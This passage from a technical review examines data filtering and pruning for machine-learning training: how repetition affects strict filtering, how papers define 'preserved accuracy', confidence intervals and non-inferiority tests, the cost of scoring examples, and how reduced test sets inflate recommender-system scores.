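The half-life τ is the number of readings after which b has halved. In Goyal and colleagues' data, b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the examples and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. With a half-life of four, chosen here for illustration, b for the best tenth is −0.107 on the fourth reading and −0.09 on the fifth, so a first reading of the fourth-best tenth then helps more than a fifth reading of the best. Goyal and colleagues likewise found that the best tenth fell behind the fourth-best after the fourth pass.

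One study tested this on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, a common filter that keeps 10% of the pool beat no filter by 7.5 points. The model had by then seen the filtered set 10 times. After about 450 million examples, or 35 passes over the filtered set, the unfiltered pool did better. Based on the study's fitted curves, the best choice was to keep the top 10% for budgets under 100 million examples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

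These are image-text models, which developers commonly train for 30 or more passes, whereas language models have rarely had more than three or four. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds the same pattern in language models trained for a single pass, so repetition can't be the whole cause. The paper ranks documents by how well they match chosen benchmarks. The best share to keep, judged by accuracy on those benchmarks, rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs (arithmetic operations) to 30% at 10²³. The paper's rule, that the best share is proportional to computation raised to the power 0.25, is rough, since it predicts a rise from 3% to only about 17%. When the amount of text increased but the model's size stayed fixed, the best share rose much more slowly. Larger models therefore seem able to learn from text that is of little use to small ones.

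### Tests with more passes and larger models

Fang and colleagues tested whether strict filtering still works at a larger scale. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens each, varying how much of that was distinct text from DCLM-baseline, as well as the weight decay (the penalty on large weights). They scored the models by a normalised average over 22 tasks.

| Passes | Distinct tokens (billions) | Score, usual weight decay | Score, doubled weight decay |
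|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 126 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Ten passes over a dataset did worse than one pass over ten times as much text of equal quality, but doubling the weight decay made up more than half of the difference. With that change, ten passes over DCLM-baseline beat one pass over RefinedWeb, the less strictly filtered collection from which DCLM-baseline takes the top 10% of documents. Repetition gave clear diminishing returns in perplexity on C4, but the pattern in task accuracy was much less clear. Fang and colleagues add that if text were much scarcer than computation, a few passes over RefinedWeb would probably be better than many over DCLM-baseline.

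Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the case where text is scarce but computation is not. They compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. For each version, they increased the model size and training time and looked for the lowest held-out loss, averaged over three other text collections.

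For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered datasets stayed ahead of the unfiltered text however long the model trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five. One of the filters removes documents that repeat their own lines or phrases, which is close to removing predictable text. This filter kept 45.3% of the tokens, and at every level of computation at least two of the other datasets gave better results.

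Large models could even learn from web documents with their words in random order, which still show which words occur together. When Mohri and colleagues added such documents to the training data, the 330-million-parameter model ended with a lower loss than without them, unless there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text.

From runs with larger pools, they estimate that leaving the text unfiltered may be best for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. They approximate computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 70 passes over the whole crawl to use that much. The forecast compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, and it concerns loss rather than accuracy on tasks. Fang and colleagues fixed the computation and measured task accuracy, so both results can hold.

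## How large a loss of accuracy is acceptable

When researchers report that a smaller dataset preserved accuracy, they usually mean that any loss stayed within a tolerance, the largest loss they are willing to accept. They often don't state this tolerance, so the same gap can count as preserved accuracy in one paper and as a loss in another.

### What counts as preserved

Chen and Zhou call a set of easy examples redundant if removing it changes performance by no more than a tolerance ε, which they let vary by task. They recommend removing about 30% of CINLI, which lowered accuracy by 2.10 points, but warn against removing 20% of OCNLI, which lowered it by 3.39. Any tolerance between these two figures would fit both recommendations, and would be more than two and a half times the largest loss mentioned in their abstract, 0.76%.

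He and colleagues require the expected loss of the two models to differ by less than ε, "a small positive number", but never say how small. They call the removal of 25% of ImageNet lossless because the gap was 0.04 points, or 20 images out of 50,000. For ImageNet-21K they use the same word for a gap of 0.13 points. They don't use it at 30% removed, where the gap was 0.31 points, so their tolerance seems to lie between 0.13 and 0.31 points.

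In *Dataset Pruning*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2022) limit the change in the model's weights instead of the loss of accuracy. They call a set of examples ε-redundant if deleting it moves the trained weights by at most ε, because they reason that networks with nearly equal weights make nearly equal predictions. Retraining without every possible set would take far too long, so they estimate how removing each example would move the weights, using influence functions, a statistical formula based on the slope and curvature of the loss. They then search for the largest set whose estimated movements add up to a vector of length at most ε. Two examples that push the weights equally far in opposite directions cancel out, so both can be removed, while a score that rates each example separately might keep both.

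They derive a bound on the resulting gap in expected loss:

loss gap = O( ε/n + m/n² )

Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number deleted, and O means "up to a constant factor". For 20,000 deletions from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, m/n² is 0.000008, so the bound depends almost entirely on ε. The paper uses ε in two ways. Its definition uses ε to limit the movement of the weights, which already includes a division by n, while its theorem uses ε to limit the sum before that division. With the definition's ε, the first term should be ε, which is 50,000 times larger than ε/n for CIFAR-10. The bound also relies on an approximation for small changes and concerns loss, so it doesn't give a number of accuracy points. In practice, removing 40% of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and nearly halved the time to convergence. When Yang and colleagues compared their method with others,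 they fixed the number of deletions and minimised the movement of the weights, so they did not set a limit on the accuracy loss.

Ayed and Hayou do not specify how much accuracy loss is acceptable at a given dataset size. They consider a selection rule valid if the gap to the best achievable model vanishes as the dataset grows. Random removal meets this criterion, although Zheng and colleagues lost 16 points of accuracy when they trained on a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The criterion identifies selection rules whose damage more data can repair, but it cannot show whether a particular reduced dataset is good enough.

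### How much of a gap is chance

Accuracy on a test set is an estimate of accuracy on all the data the model might meet. For a model with true accuracy p and T independent test examples,

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / T )

The standard error of a measured accuracy is 0.22 points at 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and 0.46 points at 69.6% accuracy on OCNLI's 10,097 test pairs. The gap between two measured accuracies has a standard error about 1.4 times as large if their errors are independent, and its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

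The table applies this to two reported losses in accuracy. Toneva and colleagues reported a loss of less than 0.2 points after removing 35% of CIFAR-10, and Chen and Zhou reported a loss of 0.74 points after removing 10% of OCNLI. The intervals assume one model trained on the full dataset and one on the reduced dataset.

| Gap | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points, CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | −0.41 to 0.81 |
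| 0.74 points, OCNLI | 0.65 | −0.53 to 2.01 |

Both intervals include zero, but they also include losses of 0.8 and 2 points, respectively, so neither result shows whether accuracy fell or held. Larger losses can go undetected with a smaller test set. With 500 sentence pairs, the OCNLI interval would extend almost 6 points to either side, and a 5-point loss might not be detected.

Accuracy also varies between training runs, because the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a smaller network trained with 500 seeds scored about 90.5% as often as it scored about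 91.0%. For ImageNet, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5 points over 50 seeds.

For a fully trained image network, adding the variation between training runs to the uncertainty from the test set's limited size mostly counts the same noise twice. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. They had guessed right on more of the borderline images in the first half but were hardly better networks. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy between runs is about a twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy.

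This doesn't hold everywhere. Jordan found real differences in quality between runs when training was short, when the test data came from a different source, and when fine-tuning a large version of BERT, so language researchers need repeated runs more than the CIFAR-10 figures suggest. In Chen and Zhou's three runs of Qwen3-0.6B on OCNLI, sorting the data and removing the easiest 10% lowered average accuracy by 0.46 points. Three runs give a poor estimate of the spread, so the 95% confidence interval needs a multiplier of about 3.3 instead of 1.96, and it runs from a gain of about 0.9 points to a loss of about 1.8.

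### Setting the limit before the test

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. This suits someone who wants to show that a method is better. It is a poor way to justify deleting data, because a noisy experiment can find no significant loss and so appear to support the deletion.

A non-inferiority test reverses the assumption. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, it starts from the hypothesis that the new method is worse by more than a chosen margin, and the data have to refute that. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives a simple procedure:

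1. Before seeing any results, fix the largest loss ε that would not matter in practice.
2. Measure the gap and its two-sided 95% confidence interval.
3. Call the new method non-inferior only if the upper limit of the interval is below ε.

A noisy experiment gives a wide interval with a high upper limit, so the method fails the non-inferiority test. In the same paper, a method counts as an efficiency gain only if it is non-inferior and also reliably uses less of some resource, such as computing time. A smaller training set should achieve both.

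Researchers can narrow the interval without collecting more test data by comparing the two models example by example. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. Let b be the number of test images that only the full-data model gets right, and c the number that only the reduced-data model gets right. Then

gap = (b − c) / T

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / T

Jordan's results imply that, for two runs of his network, one run is right and the other wrong on about 420 of the 10,000 images. If one run alone is right on 220 of these and the other alone on 200, the accuracy gap is 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.20 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 0.31 points. Averaging over several seeds narrows the confidence interval further. The table shows the result of testing a gap of 0.2 points against a tolerance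 of 0.5 points.

| Comparison | 95% interval | Non-inferior at 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, treated as unrelated | −0.41 to 0.81 | No |
| One run each, compared image by image | −0.20 to 0.60 | No |
| Average of five runs each | 0.02 to 0.38 | Yes |

The loss in the last row is real but acceptable, because its interval excludes zero and stays below 0.5. That interval describes average accuracy on these 10,000 images, and an interval for new images would need to be somewhat wider.

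The same calculation applies to OCNLI, where the loss of 0.74 points is 75 sentence pairs. This loss is unlikely to be due to chance if exactly one of the two models was right on fewer than about 1,450 pairs. Chen and Zhou do not publish the answers for each pair, so readers cannot check this. Inference datasets also complicate the calculation because several hypotheses often share a premise, and a model that misreads the premise may get all of them wrong. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a paired comparison for such grouped test data that treats each group, rather than each example, as independent.

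How large the margin should be is a matter of judgement. *On approximate robust confidence distributions* (2022) points out that with too strict a margin, researchers will often fail to confirm a method that is good enough, and with too loose a one they will accept methods that aren't. It adds that in medicine, arbitrary judgement and the sponsor's budget influence the choice. Margins differ widely in practice:

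- *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, which accepted a margin of 8 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the treatment passed.
- *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points of accuracy, because its 2,000 test items can't resolve much less.
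- *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) allows a loss of 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It justifies this as too small to matter in use, about a tenth of the effect under study, and about as large as the variation between seeds.

Setting the acceptable loss at the smallest difference the test can detect is easy to defend statistically, but it means that researchers accept larger losses when the test set is smaller. For data deletion, it makes more sense to decide first how much accuracy to give up for the saved computation, and then to choose a test set and a number of runs that can detect a loss of that size.

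### Percentage points near the ceiling

The same drop in accuracy, measured in percentage points, increases errors by a larger proportion when the network starts out more accurate. On 10,000 images, a drop from 95% to 94% raises the number of errors from 500 to 600, or 20%, while a drop from 70% to 69% raises it from 3,000 to 3,100, or about 3%. The MNIST network of Toneva and colleagues had an error of 0.8%, so losing one point would more than double its errors. Yang and colleagues lost 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, which would mean 26% more errors for a network that starts at 95%.

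One alternative is to set the tolerance as a relative increase in error. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) uses a paired non-inferiority test of this kind to check whether one training setting can safely be left untuned. A limit of 5% more errors allows a loss of 1.5 points at 70% accuracy but only 0.25 points at 95%. This is fairer to accurate models, but checking it at high accuracy takes more test images or more runs. The standard error of 0.22 points at 95% accuracy equals 4.4% of the errors, while the 0.46 points on OCNLI equal only 1.5%.

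### Limits that come after the results

If researchers choose the tolerance after they have seen the test accuracies, they can always find one that the reduced dataset meets. Choosing the removal rate from the test accuracies also favors the reduced dataset. Chen and Zhou tried nine rates on each dataset and used the test accuracies to decide which to recommend. If nine reduced datasets were equally good, with a spread between runs of 0.15 points, as in Jordan's experiment, the best of the nine would still look about 0.2 points better than the average by luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the rate on validation data and using the test set once, to check that rate against a tolerance they have already written down.

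A reduced dataset can also meet the tolerance without any help from the difficulty score. When He and colleagues removed 25% of ImageNet at random, accuracy fell by 1.76 points to 77.82%. Under the 2-point margin of *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, this would count as preserved accuracy, so there would be no reason to compute a score. Readers need a random baseline to tell whether a score helped.

A limit on average accuracy allows large losses in individual classes, as the worst-class results on ImageNet showed. A second limit on worst-class accuracy would rule out such losses, but it is hard to check because ImageNet has only 50 test images per class. At 75% accuracy, the standard error for one class is about 6 points, so a drop of 10 points could be due to chance.

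### Setting the cost of scoring against the saving

How much loss is acceptable depends on how much computation the deletion saves after subtracting the computation used to score the examples. *UNSEEN* (2025) gives the usual calculation. With N training examples and batches of B, training a scoring model on the full set takes N/B steps per pass. Training on what remains after deleting a share p takes N(1 − p)/B, so the total is N(2 − p)/B. With 30% removed, scoring the examples and then training once takes 1.7 times as much computation as training on the full set.

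Over k runs on the same reduced dataset, the total is 1 + k(1 − p) full runs, compared with k without deletion. The two are equal when k = 1/p, which is two runs if 50% of the examples are removed and ten if 10% are. The low removal rates that are safest for accuracy therefore need the most runs before they reduce the total.

Scoring can take less computation. *Lightweight Edge Learning via Dataset Pruning* (2026) takes scores from a short warm-up at the start of training and spreads that overhead over the rest of training. Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, train a network on a random 10% to 25% of the data and compute scores only for those examples. Each remaining example gets either a weighted average of its nearest neighbours' scores or a prediction from a small second network that uses a graph of neighbouring examples. They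 tested this with He and colleagues' dynamic uncertainty score, removing half of the ImageNet images, which were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The time for random removal in the table is an estimate from their other timings.

| How the half was chosen | Scoring and training (minutes) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 460 | 58.56% |
| Scores from a 10% sample, nearest neighbours | 581 | 58.51% |
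| Scores from a 20% sample, nearest neighbours | 687 | 58.74% |
| Scores from a 20% sample, graph network | 829 | 58.89% |
| Scores from training on everything | 1,367 | 59.08% |

The scores that took the least computation did no better than random removal, and those that took the most gained half a point for about three times the computation. Scoring was more worthwhile on a million artificial images in the CIFAR-100 classes, with 95% removed. Random removal reached 67.38%, nearest neighbours with a 10% sample reached 68.81% in 114 minutes, and full scoring reached 71.42% in 412 minutes.

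Schmidt and colleagues count every step from scoring to the final training run. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* also lists the time for each stage, including the search for the best selection settings, but states that it excludes the pretraining of a publicly available network. Counting these steps matters less when one reduced dataset is used for many runs. Yang and colleagues trained 720 different networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to find the best design, which took 113 minutes instead of 3,029 on the full dataset. They report the same 113 minutes for random images and for three scoring methods, so the figure excludes scoring time. Since one network took about 4 minutes to train on the full dataset, a scoring run would add little to the total. The loss of accuracy from training on 1,000 images didn't matter either, as long as the networks kept the same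 ranking. The design chosen with their subset reached 85.7% accuracy after training on all the images, compared with 85.9% for the design chosen with the full dataset and 79.4% for the one chosen with random images.

### Reducing the test set as well

A limit on accuracy loss means little if researchers also remove the same kinds of examples from the test set. For example, researchers working on recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from past choices, often drop users with few recorded choices because there is little to learn from them. They usually do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, which makes the test easier because these users' preferences are hard to predict.

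*Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, a bachelor's thesis (Winter, 2025), measured the effect of removing users with fewer than 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 choices, using eleven algorithms on five datasets. Even the lowest threshold removed 86% of the users in a dataset of Yelp reviews. In the MovieLens film ratings, a threshold of 20 left 15% of the users but 61% of the ratings. Winter measured quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the user liked appear near the top of ten recommendations.

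When both training and test data lacked the less active users, most traditional algorithms seemed to improve. At a threshold of 100, one of them scored 96% higher on average than on the full data. Winter then kept the reduced training sets but drew test sets of the same size from the unreduced data, and the scores of four traditional algorithms fell by an average of 95%.

Three other algorithms (BPR, SimpleX and DiffRec) did not collapse. They often scored higher on the unreduced test data, but their scores fell as the threshold rose. SimpleX went from 0.222 at a threshold of 5 to 0.025 at 100. The four that collapsed all came from one software library and these three from another, so differences in how the libraries handle users missing from the training data may explain part of the contrast. Winter also left models trained on the full data out of the second test. The thesis therefore shows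 how much a reduced test set can inflate an algorithm's score, but not how much the deletion itself reduced quality.

Deleting easy examples from a test set lowers measured accuracy, as it did on the filtered SNLI test of Le Bras and colleagues, because the remaining questions are harder. Whether the test becomes easier or harder, the accuracy gap reflects changes in both the model and the test, and no choice of acceptable loss can separate the two.
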